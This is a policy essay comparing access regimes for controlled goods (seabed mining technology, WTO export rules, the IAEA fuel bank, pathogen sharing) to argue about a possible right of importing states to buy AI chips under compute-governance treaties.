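Each applicant had to propose a site big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve one half for the Enterprise or for developing states. Because an operator would need technology to mine a reserved site, Article 5 of the Convention's Annex III required every mining contract to include a promise to share it. If the Authority asked, the contractor had to make its equipment and know-how available to the Enterprise "on fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions", according to an unofficial copy of the text published by IMOA, a Philippine institute for maritime affairs. The Enterprise could invoke the promise only if it had failed to find equally good technology on the open market. A developing state that applied for a reserved site had the same right if the Enterprise had not already used it against that contractor and the technology would not pass to a third country.

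The duty also affected companies that had no contract with the Authority. For example, if a mining consortium wanted to use a specialist firm's pump that was not on general sale, it had to get the firm's written assurance that it would license the pump to the Enterprise on request. If the firm declined, the consortium could not use the pump. These obligations were to last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

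The drafters also provided for enforcement through compulsory dispute settlement, and the Convention set up a Seabed Disputes Chamber within its tribunal in Hamburg. A contractor that broke its promise risked a fine or the loss of its contract. If the two sides disagreed over price, either could go to binding commercial arbitration, and a contractor had 45 days to improve an offer the arbitrators found unfair. Article 5 therefore specified the seller, the buyer, the goods, a standard for the price and a body to settle disputes, none of which Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies.

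In January 1982, before the text was final, President Reagan declared that the convention should not contain "provisions for the mandatory transfer of private technology" if the Senate was to approve it (Reagan Library, 1982). The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April with the duty to transfer technology included, by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He said that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product (Reagan Library, 1982). That figure overstates the opposition to technology transfer, because it includes the Soviet Union, which abstained over the treatment of early investors (Oxman, *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, 1994).

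American officials considered the duty to transfer technology burdensome, harmful to intellectual property, and objectionable in principle and as a precedent. The precedent may have mattered most, because Reagan conceded in July that world markets did not justify mining the seabed. He also objected to the voting rules and to provisions he thought would deter mining, so it is hard to say whether technology transfer alone would have kept the United States out. Most other industrial states signed the Convention but did not ratify it.

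The developing states had a right on paper but nobody to exercise it against. By 1993 the Convention was about to receive the sixty ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. The mining authority it created would have lacked most of the states that had mining companies or could pay its costs. Since 1990 the Secretary-General had been holding informal consultations to meet the industrial states' objections, and these led to an agreement that the General Assembly adopted in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Section 5 of the agreement's annex, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), states that Article 5 "shall not apply".

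Under the new text, the Enterprise and developing states must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask contractors and the states sponsoring them to co-operate in "facilitating" a purchase on commercial terms that protect intellectual property. The negotiators thus replaced an enforceable duty with the word "facilitate", which importing states have argued over since 1968. They also relieved governments of any duty to pay for the Enterprise's mines, guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's Council, and gave groups of industrial states the power to block its decisions.

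Giving up the right brought most industrial states into the Convention, but the United States, which signed the 1994 agreement, has ratified neither text. The Enterprise still does not operate independently. An interim Director General submitted the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026) in May. According to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*, the Authority's 2026 session ended without agreed rules for commercial mining.

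The first case between opposing parties in the Seabed Disputes Chamber eventually came from a contractor. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that The Metals Company, through its American arm, applied to the US government for permits covering many of the areas in its contracts with the Authority. The Authority opened an inquiry into the company's compliance in July 2025, and in June 2026 two of the company's subsidiaries took the Authority to the tribunal, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the case as the first judicial examination of the limits on the Authority's discretion.

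### Export restrictions in trade law

The main WTO rule on export restrictions is also an Article XI, that of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It forbids members to ban or restrict exports to one another by quotas, licences or other measures apart from duties and taxes. The rule applies only to governments, so no WTO member breaks it when a chemical company chooses not to sell thiodiglycol to a dye works, but the buyer's government can complain if the company's government refuses it an export licence.

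A WTO complaint begins with consultations. If these have not settled the dispute after sixty days, the complaining government can request a panel of trade experts, and the other government can delay the panel by one meeting at most. A government that loses must withdraw or change its measure. If it does not, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs.

The clearest successes were against China. In 2009 the United States, the European Union and Mexico complained to the WTO about Chinese export duties and quotas on nine raw materials, including bauxite, coke, magnesium and zinc. China answered that it was conserving resources and reducing pollution. When it joined the WTO in 2001, however, China had promised to abolish export duties except on listed products. The panel and the Appellate Body held that the duties broke this promise and that environmental exceptions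 did not excuse them. A member may restrict exports to conserve a scarce resource only if it also limits its own production or consumption, and China had not shown that it did. China also defended its bauxite quota under an exception for critical shortages. The judges rejected this defence because the exception covers only temporary measures, and China had kept the quota for about a decade.

The United States, the European Union and Japan brought a similar case in 2012 over China's export quotas and duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China again argued that the restrictions were for conservation. The 2014 rulings treated the quotas as industrial policy, because limiting sales to foreign buyers does little to slow mining if domestic factories can buy what foreigners can't. China dropped the quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May. The process had taken about three years,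 and importers received nothing for the orders they lost in the meantime, since WTO remedies are not retroactive. But China lifted the restrictions for everyone, including importers in developing countries whose governments had taken no part in the case.

The complainants in all these cases were large economies that could retaliate effectively. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005 and later obtained permission to suspend protection of American intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year. The United States has not fully complied, and Antigua has not used the permission. A small importing state would probably be in a similar position if it won a case over a refused licence.

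### The security exception

GATT Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to fissionable materials, relates to trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers action under the United Nations Charter, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council. The wording about fissionable materials would give a strong defence to an exporter that refuses to sell centrifuge parts.

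For seventy years no panel ruled on what the exception allows. The first ruling came in a case Ukraine brought after Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and other markets. Russia argued that a member alone decides when its security is at stake and that the panel had no power to review the claim. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, took a similar position.

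In April 2019 the panel disagreed with both but still ruled for Russia. It held that the words "which it considers" let a government judge what its security requires, but that a panel can check for itself whether there was a war or an emergency. An emergency means something like armed conflict, latent conflict, or a crisis engulfing a state, and political or economic quarrels are not enough. The government must also state its security interests in good faith, with more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict, and the measure must be at least a plausible way of protecting them. Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 easily met this test.

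The test still leaves suppliers much freedom, since a plausible link is a low standard. It mainly excludes claims where nothing resembling an emergency exists. In December 2022 panels rejected American security defences on that ground in two sets of cases, over tariffs on steel and aluminium and over origin labels for goods from Hong Kong. The United States appealed. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because Washington had blocked the appointment of new members, so the rulings have no legal effect.

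China filed its complaint about American chip controls, case DS615, on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel ruling. It challenged the controls on advanced computing chips, items for supercomputers and chip-making equipment, and accused the United States of stretching national security too far, as Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, reported for the Third World Network. The request cites several rules, including the one that a member must treat all others equally, and WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. Taiwan asked to join the consultations the following month, citing its 26 per cent share of world semiconductor revenue. In its reply, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) reserved its view that national security falls outside WTO dispute settlement.

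USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed the case as pending in January 2026. No panel appears to have heard it, although China could have demanded one early in 2023. China may see no point in winning a ruling that the United States can appeal to an appellate body that does not function. A strict reading of the security exception would also threaten China's own controls on rare earths and other critical materials. In 2019 South Korea complained about Japanese licensing of three chemicals that its chip makers needed, but the panel never sat. Seoul withdrew the case in 2023, when the two governments repaired their relations and Japan eased the controls. The complaint may still have given Japan a reason to settle.

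No importing state seems to have brought a WTO case over a licence refused under Australia Group rules. If one did, the exporting state could cite the GATT clause on goods for a military establishment, provided it had evidence that the buyer, such as a dye works, was a front. Without such evidence, it could still try to argue that licensing is necessary to protect human life, a ground GATT allows subject to conditions, but it would have to give the panel its reasons, which no access clause requires.

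### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A nuclear power plant that runs out of fuel has to shut down, and few companies can enrich uranium. The IAEA has therefore held a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, at the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan since 2019. The reserve is 90 tonnes, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*, roughly enough for the first load of one large reactor or about three refuellings.

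A state may buy from the bank only when an exceptional disruption has cut off supply to a nuclear power plant and the state cannot obtain uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way. The state must be complying with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that is in force, and the IAEA's governing board must have no open safeguards issue with it. The Director General decides whether the request meets these criteria and keeps the board informed, and the state cannot appeal a refusal. The buyer pays the market price so that the agency can refill the reserve.

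There is no public record of any state drawing on the bank. The most serious recent break in fuel supply came when Ukraine stopped buying from Russia in 2022 and turned to the American company Westinghouse. That suggests the market can replace a supplier fairly well, at least for a country with powerful backers. The bank's value as insurance remains untested. The bank also has practical limits. It holds uranium hexafluoride, which a commercial firm must still make into fuel for the particular reactor. Because the bank is in landlocked Kazakhstan, the IAEA had to sign transit agreements with Russia and China, both members of the NSG.

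Donors funded the bank partly to make national enrichment less attractive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, pledged $50 million in 2006 on the condition that others gave $100 million. Its co-chairman, Sam Nunn, later presented the bank as an alternative to enrichment programmes, the Arms Control Association reported. The European Union, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States supplied the rest. The IAEA's *Fully Stocked and Operational* puts the total pledged at $150 million, enough to cover estimated costs until 2036.

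Earlier offers, including President Bush's 2004 plan, explicitly made fuel supply conditional on giving up enrichment and reprocessing. In 2006 six countries that enriched uranium, including France, Russia and the United States, offered assured fuel to states that chose not to pursue either. Countries such as South Africa, Argentina and Brazil worried that they would give up a right that Article IV calls inalienable while the states making the offer kept their own plants. They also worried that they would depend for fuel on the same few governments whose refusals the guarantee was supposed to cover. Iran could cite its stake in a French-based enrichment consortium, which it bought in the 1970s and which never supplied it with any uranium.

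Some states remained suspicious of fuel reserves even when buyers did not have to give up enrichment. Russia's offer of a reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, had no such condition, but eight members of the IAEA's governing board voted against it in November 2009, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. A year later the board approved the IAEA's own fuel bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. The IAEA states that the bank does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities.

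The bank requires very little of supplier governments. It provides for one emergency purchase from an international stock, and NSG members can still refuse sales as before. The British-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which the IAEA lists among the other supply mechanisms its board has approved, goes further. Under it, a supplier government promises in advance not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. Such commitments are rare, and this one covers the service of enriching uranium but not the machines.

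### Pathogens for vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine supply, and many poor countries waited months for doses. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 partly to prevent a repeat. Under its central exchange, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers give WHO access to some of the products they make from this material.

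In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO access to 20 per cent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026). WHO would distribute them according to risk and need, with special attention to developing countries. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports that the manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent at "affordable prices" (*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, 2026). The treaty text describes the 20 per cent as a target.

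Influenza provides a precedent. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Other countries could not track the virus properly without Indonesia's samples. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework under which vaccine makers that receive pandemic flu viruses sign contracts committing part of their future output. No influenza pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver on time.

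The mechanism for the wider Pandemic Agreement does not yet exist. Governments adopted the agreement by leaving the details for later, according to Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The details were to go in an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, due in May 2026, but that month the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Talks in November again ended without a text, and the target is now May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs sixty ratifications.

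One dispute over enforcement is whether the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement should include complete contracts or only minimum requirements that WHO would use to negotiate with each manufacturer later. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that in December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly from the Africa Group and an allied group of developing countries, submitted draft standard contracts. Complete contracts are safer for a country that expects to need the vaccines, because with only minimum requirements, WHO would have to bargain over the remaining terms with companies that may already have the samples.

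The Africa Group and the European Union have also proposed competing models. Both include a network of laboratories, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts, but they differ on who holds the samples and data, and on when a user must give something in return. That timing could determine whether the right has any practical value, because a company can design some modern vaccines from a genetic sequence alone. If it can download the sequence from an open database before signing a contract, WHO has little left to withhold. In September the negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to leave influenza out, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, an account for the Third World Network.

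A signed contract would not guarantee access either, because a contract that binds only the manufacturer does not stop its government from refusing an export licence. In 2021, when infections rose at home, India held back COVID-19 vaccine exports by its largest manufacturer, although COVAX, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries, had contracted for many of the doses. WTO rules might not have helped, because they permit temporary export limits to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product.

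### What suppliers wanted in return

Suppliers have accepted binding limits on their export policy most readily where they also buy from others. Under WTO rules, the United States can complain about Chinese limits on rare earth exports and must answer complaints about its own export limits, and for most goods it gains more from these rules than it loses. States that export enrichment equipment rarely need to import it, so a rule protecting buyers of centrifuges would give them almost nothing. Suppliers can also tolerate the WTO rules because the security exception lets them keep control of the goods they worry about most.

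Under the seabed duty, miners would get a contract for a site in return for their technology. The American government had reason to think its companies could do without that contract, because a US law of 1980 already provided for American permits to mine the international seabed. The Metals Company is relying on that law now, although its legality under international law is disputed. Developing states controlled the votes at the conference but had no practical control over the nodules, and the Convention could not bind a country that stayed out. The pandemic negotiators have a better starting point because outbreaks often begin in countries that need the vaccines, and companies want the samples early. This advantage shrinks once a virus spreads to the companies' own countries.

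What suppliers have to hand over also matters. A tonne of fuel or a million vaccine doses can meet a buyer's immediate need without making the buyer a competitor, whereas designs, manuals and training can create one. Seabed miners would have had to provide all three to an Enterprise that intended to compete with them. The pandemic agreement makes the same distinction, setting a numerical target for doses but relying on transfers that both sides willingly agree to for the technology to make them. Non-Aligned states that want a full national fuel cycle are asking for the know-how, which suppliers have been least willing to be obliged to provide.

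Donors supported the fuel bank largely because its cost was limited: they paid once for a fixed quantity of uranium and took on no continuing duty. The importing states accepted it after the condition they most disliked was removed, though some only abstained. Their gain is correspondingly small, one reserve, meant for a particular kind of emergency, that no state has yet asked to use.

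## The arguments for and against a right of access to AI chips

There is no agreement on compute, so an importing state can judge what one might offer only by looking at researchers' proposals. The proposals differ on who may buy AI chips and who checks the buyer, but they generally leave suppliers free to refuse a sale.

### What the proposals offer importers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the scheme closest to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier training runs, the large computations companies use to build their most capable AI models, and would monitor whether states apply them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless it had been found to comply with the standards.

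Before the university could buy chips for its translation model under Belfield's agreement, its government would have to regulate frontier training at home and accept international monitoring. An exporter could then sell the chips but would not have to. Access is therefore a reward for compliance. If a state lost access and later complied again, the participating states could "reassess", so the governments that had withheld the chips would also decide when to release them.

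Belfield concedes that critics could call the agreement unfair because, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He also expects large importers without effective AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent it. He responds that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states, including China, a way back in.

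The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Export controls would keep chips from states outside the coalition. The paper mentions access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a benefit that could encourage states to join, so here too access is a reward.

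*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two of the institute's researchers, is more specific. Article VI would let parties sell AI chips only with authorisation from a new International Superintelligence Agency. Sales between parties would have a "presumption of approval", and sales to non-parties a "presumption of denial". Sales of chipmaking machines would have no presumption of approval even between parties, and the agency would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty.

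This presumption comes closer to a right than anything else in these schemes, but it binds the agency and not the seller. If an exporting government refused the university's order, the agency would have nothing to approve. The university's government could raise a concern under the treaty's dispute procedure. The other government would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify its position within five days, after which the treaty's Executive Council could take it up. But the Council's powers are designed for states that are building dangerous AI. It can reprimand violators, impose more monitoring on them, make them give up hardware or call for sanctions, and none of these would get chips to a buyer.

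The draft sets a firmer procedure for training runs than for chip sales. A party must report a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to the agency, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can extend this deadline repeatedly, but the party can appeal against excessive delay. Article VI sets no comparable deadline for chip sales.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, approaches the subject from development policy. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) consider how states and companies could spread the benefits of AI. For compute, their main options are a shared pool, modelled on CERN, where European states pooled resources for particle physics, and subsidies for chips or for cloud computing, which lets users rent chips in somebody else's data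 centre. They doubt that leading states will often buy or subsidise chips for other governments, because doing so runs against the leading states' interests.

Under most of these options, access would be at the donor's discretion. A pool could give its users more dependable access by allocating computing time according to published criteria, which Dennis and colleagues want the intended users to help write. Donors could also tie access to participation in safety agreements, making it the kind of reward Belfield has in mind.

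### Who gets chips now

For now, the United States decides most of these questions alone. Its export rules cover both chips made in America and advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have had national caps, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have remained barred from buying them. The caps angered many governments, but importing states would at least have known roughly how many chips to expect.

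After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department did not formally rescind most of the rule until 19 November 2026, when a replacement took effect.

The replacement has no worldwide tiers. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Department has added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. It can add more destinations through a mechanism described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for the United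 Arab Emirates, under which transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities don't need a licence.

The Commerce Department also restricts rented computing. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure of chip speed), or about 760 H100s. Officials review licence applications case by case.

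Governments make deals with individual companies in addition to the rules. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, after both had promised to meet security and reporting requirements. This resembles Belfield's reward for compliance, except that a single government sets the terms and judges whether the buyer has met them.

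Most countries are on neither list, and universities there can still order chips for their own research without an American licence. But this is only current policy, and it can change quickly. The Commerce Department released the new rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, with a limited grace period for goods already on their way. A university in Malaysia could have bought chips without a licence at the start of that week but would have needed one by the end.

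### What importing states have asked for

Importing governments have mostly asked for access to AI in general terms. The published aims of the Russian draft on AI and the Chinese resolutions on peaceful uses do not include a specific number of chips or a body to review refused licences.

Earlier proposals were about money and capacity. In 2024 the United Nations' AI Advisory Body argued for sharing the benefits of AI on grounds of sustainable development and self-determination. According to Belfield, a French national commission recommended a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, took up the idea. Such a fund could buy chips for the university, but a licensing office could still block their export.

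Part of the reason may be that importing states want different things. Dennis and colleagues distinguish the wish for economic growth from the wish for technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop and regulate technology on its own terms. A government interested in growth may be satisfied if its clinics and farmers can use a good foreign model cheaply, but one interested in self-determination wants its own people to train models on computers that nobody abroad can switch off. A compute agreement that puts inspectors in the data centre suits the second government poorly, even if the chips arrive on time, because it requires accepting some outside control.

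### The case for an enforceable right

Importing states could base a claim to chips on the obligations a compute agreement would place on them. Under the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, a party has 120 days to gather its larger groups of chips into declared facilities. It must send the agency a register of them and update it at least every 90 days. The agency may monitor chip use continuously and carry out up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, with access to the site within 24 hours. The party also accepts the limits on training. These duties are specific, while the matching benefit is a presumption that others will not object to a sale. Importing states already face a similar imbalance under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

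The same draft would also make it harder for a state to produce its own chips. A state that cannot buy centrifuges is still free to build them, but Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on better chip designs and on advances in chip fabrication, and the agency could ban it outright. A party that wanted a chip industry would also need permission to import chipmaking machines. If a treaty takes away most of the freedom to make a technology, its parties have a stronger case for a guaranteed chance to buy it.

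A sceptic can reply that few importing states are giving up much. Chip-making is so concentrated that Dennis and colleagues think it may be viable only where some advanced manufacturing already exists. The sceptic is right about most countries, but Brazil, India and Malaysia already have semiconductor firms or assembly plants and might reasonably ask what they would receive for limiting them.

Importers are also more vulnerable to their suppliers with chips than with reactors, because AI chips are typically useful for a few years and then need replacing. Belfield counts this in his scheme's favour, since a state cannot stockpile enough chips to outlast a refusal to supply them. But a supplier could also attach a new demand to each generation of hardware. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could introduce controls on goods that would otherwise have spread through the market,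 then offer to relax them in return for an agreement that mainly protects its lead. They also warn that a country that has planned around promised benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdraws them.

Future chips may make the exposure worse. As a safeguard against smuggling, Belfield proposes a design in which each chip would slow down or stop unless another party regularly renewed its digital certificate. But whoever issued the certificates could disable the university's computers after it had paid for them, and a right that covered only the original sale would not help.

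An enforceable right would address these problems more directly than a promise of good will. It would also give hesitant governments a better reason to join, since a benefit that suppliers can withdraw at any time is of little use in long-term budgeting. But the right would have to bind the few governments able to supply the chips, and they would have to agree to it.

### The case for supplier discretion

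According to Belfield, companies from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the AI chip supply chain. Many steps in the chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. These five governments can coordinate without importers, and they already do. Accepting a duty to sell would mean giving up their current power to refuse. The governments of seabed miners refused a comparable duty even when it came with a mining site.

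How much leverage importing states have depends on the purpose of the agreement. Belfield proposes a club of suppliers and approved buyers, which works without any particular importer. Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt to dangerous training, which fails if one capable state stays out, so each state's participation should matter more. They expect, however, that a coalition of the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states through persuasion and benefits, and could use economic sanctions where those were not enough. A government that believed this would see little need to offer importers a right of access.

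Suppliers can also argue that refusing to sell is the mildest way to enforce a compute agreement. The draft treaty provides for sanctions and, beyond them, "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. If an exporter with a worrying intelligence report had to win a tribunal case before it could hold back a shipment, it would lose the one measure that harms nobody and is easy to reverse. Its next options would be far more dangerous, including for the importing state.

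The nature of the chips strengthens this argument. Reactor fuel is poor weapons material until someone reprocesses it, which gives inspectors a chance to notice. The university's chips need no conversion, because the same hardware can train a translation model or a forbidden one. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 2,000 of them running at half speed would reach the banned total of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days. Monitoring could distinguish permitted from forbidden training, but Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and a government can expel inspectors.

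A fixed entitlement would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an allocation that was harmless when a treaty was signed could, two years later, achieve what would originally have taken nine times as much computing. Suppliers could reasonably object to promising a quantity of chips without knowing what they will be able to do.

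Some of these worries are less serious than they look. The draft treaty reflects a greater fear of AI than almost any exporting government has, yet it still presumes approval for chip sales between parties. If Anyone Builds It explains in its notes on the article that chips have a fairly short effect on a country's capacity, while a chip factory could keep producing for years after its owner had left the treaty. That supports strict discretion over factory equipment, like the NSG's discretion over enrichment technology, but it is a poor argument for unlimited discretion over chips.

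Discretion also lets suppliers mix security with commerce. In the five newly controlled countries, recipients with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement and only have to report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian university would need a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install in Malaysia without one. Washington has a security reason for the exemption, since it can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. The rule still gives American firms an advantage over local rivals, and the importing state has no forum in which to ask whether security required the exemption.

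A supplier might add that the university does not need chips because it can use foreign AI services or freely downloadable models. That is correct for many purposes, and Dennis and colleagues think that most people will not need to build their own systems. But services can also be withheld. In January 2025 the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. A translation model for a language with few speakers may also not exist until somebody in the region trains it.

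### Access for parties in good standing

An agreement could take a middle position between obliging suppliers to sell chips and giving them complete discretion. It could presume that a party in good standing may buy chips, and let that party ask for a review if a supplier refuses. The parts of this arrangement already exist separately. The IAEA fuel bank makes a clean safeguards record a condition of sale. The draft AI treaty includes the presumption for sales, and a deadline and an appeal for training runs.

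Under this arrangement the supplier can still stop a shipment on the day it receives a warning, and the refusal stands during the review. But it can no longer refuse without ever explaining why. If the university's government had declared its chips and admitted inspectors, the supplier would have to give the reviewers a reason connected with the agreement, such as evidence of smuggling or an undeclared data centre. Protecting its own cloud companies would not be an acceptable reason.

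Importing states would gain less than a right to be supplied, but the gain would answer their most consistent complaint in the nuclear and chemical disputes, that a few exporters judge them in private. Compliance would also bring a definite benefit, because a government deciding whether to accept inspections would know that exporters must justify refusing to supply a state with a clean record.

One objection from importers is that a review without the power to order anything might leave them with a right they could not enforce, as with Article IV. A supplier that lost could ignore the finding. Whether that mattered would depend on what consequences the agreement attached to a finding and whether other suppliers would then be willing to sell.

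The draft treaty's Executive Council, which would review refusals, has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region. Each has one vote and most decisions need a majority, so no supplier can veto them. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council begins with only the United States and China, and other powerful states may join later. An importer refused by the United States would then be appealing to the United States and China. The two governments might sometimes disagree, but a small state could hardly count on that when its orders worried them both.

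Suppliers would object that their best evidence comes from spies, and that a reviewer who cannot see it will find the refusal unjustified. Inspections only partly solve this serious problem. The agency could check a specific allegation against the buyer's declared chips without learning where the allegation came from, but an allegation about an undeclared site might reveal its source. A government would probably sometimes accept an adverse finding rather than show its evidence. That is tolerable if the finding does not force it to ship anything, which is one reason suppliers might accept review but refuse a tribunal that could order sales.

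Good standing also needs a test that looks at a state's current conduct and not just its membership, because the Non-Aligned Movement's wording would have kept Iran eligible for supplies after the IAEA found it non-compliant. Belfield's scheme applies such a test by making access depend on a finding of compliance, but importers would trust the finding only if somebody other than the suppliers made it.

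Rented computing could make the middle position easier to accept. If a supplier had unresolved doubts about the university, it could let the translation project go ahead on chips in a monitored data centre abroad while the review continued, and withdraw access if the doubts proved justified. Dennis and colleagues list this flexibility among the advantages of cloud computing for providers. A government that wants self-determination would still have the dependence it hoped to escape, so it might accept rented time as a stopgap during a dispute but not as the supplier's final answer.

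## What a right of access would stop suppliers from doing

A compute agreement could promise importing states a presumption of approval with review. It could also promise less, by protecting only what they do with chips they already own, or more, by obliging suppliers to sell. The table lists five clauses from weakest to strongest, each including the ones before it. Governments have not negotiated any of them for AI chips, so the best guides to their effects are the older treaties and current American practice.

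| May a supplier still... | Liberty to use compute | Duty to give reasons | Presumption of approval, with review | Reserve | Duty to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse without explanation? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| attach political conditions? | Yes | Yes, openly | No | No | No |
| cap chips by country? | Yes | Yes, openly | Not for compliant parties | Not for compliant parties | Not for compliant parties |
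| serve home customers first? | Yes | Yes, openly | Companies may, but governments may not require it | The same, except for the reserved share | Only after filling the orders it owes |
| refuse together with other suppliers? | Yes | Yes, if each explains itself | Only if each has its own evidence | The same, but the buyer can turn to the reserve | Only against a party found in breach |
| switch off remote access? | Yes, but not chips the buyer owns | Yes, with reasons | Only for a breach or a documented risk | The same, but never the reserve's capacity | Only against a party found in breach |

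Under all five clauses, a supplier could still refuse to supply a party found in breach of the agreement or any state outside it. It could charge the market price, check who its buyers are and prosecute smugglers. It could also withhold chipmaking machines, unless the clause covered them.

### From a liberty to a duty

If an agreement gave states only a liberty to use compute peacefully, suppliers could still refuse every chip a state ordered. They could not disable chips it had already bought, or limit their use beyond what the agreement itself required. Even this limited liberty would conflict with the American rule of November 2026. Under that rule, as National Law Review explains, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the owner starts renting them to Chinese companies on a large scale. Exporters must generally warn buyers of this, so Washington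 could argue that the buyer accepted the condition. To prevent this, the drafters would have to add a provision that a party cannot give up the liberty in a sales contract. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such provision, which is why the United Arab Emirates could promise not to enrich uranium.

A duty to give reasons would have mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, though the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass one model's safeguards. A government could cut off access to rented chips in the same way. Under this clause, it would have to explain its security concern to the governments of the affected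 customers.

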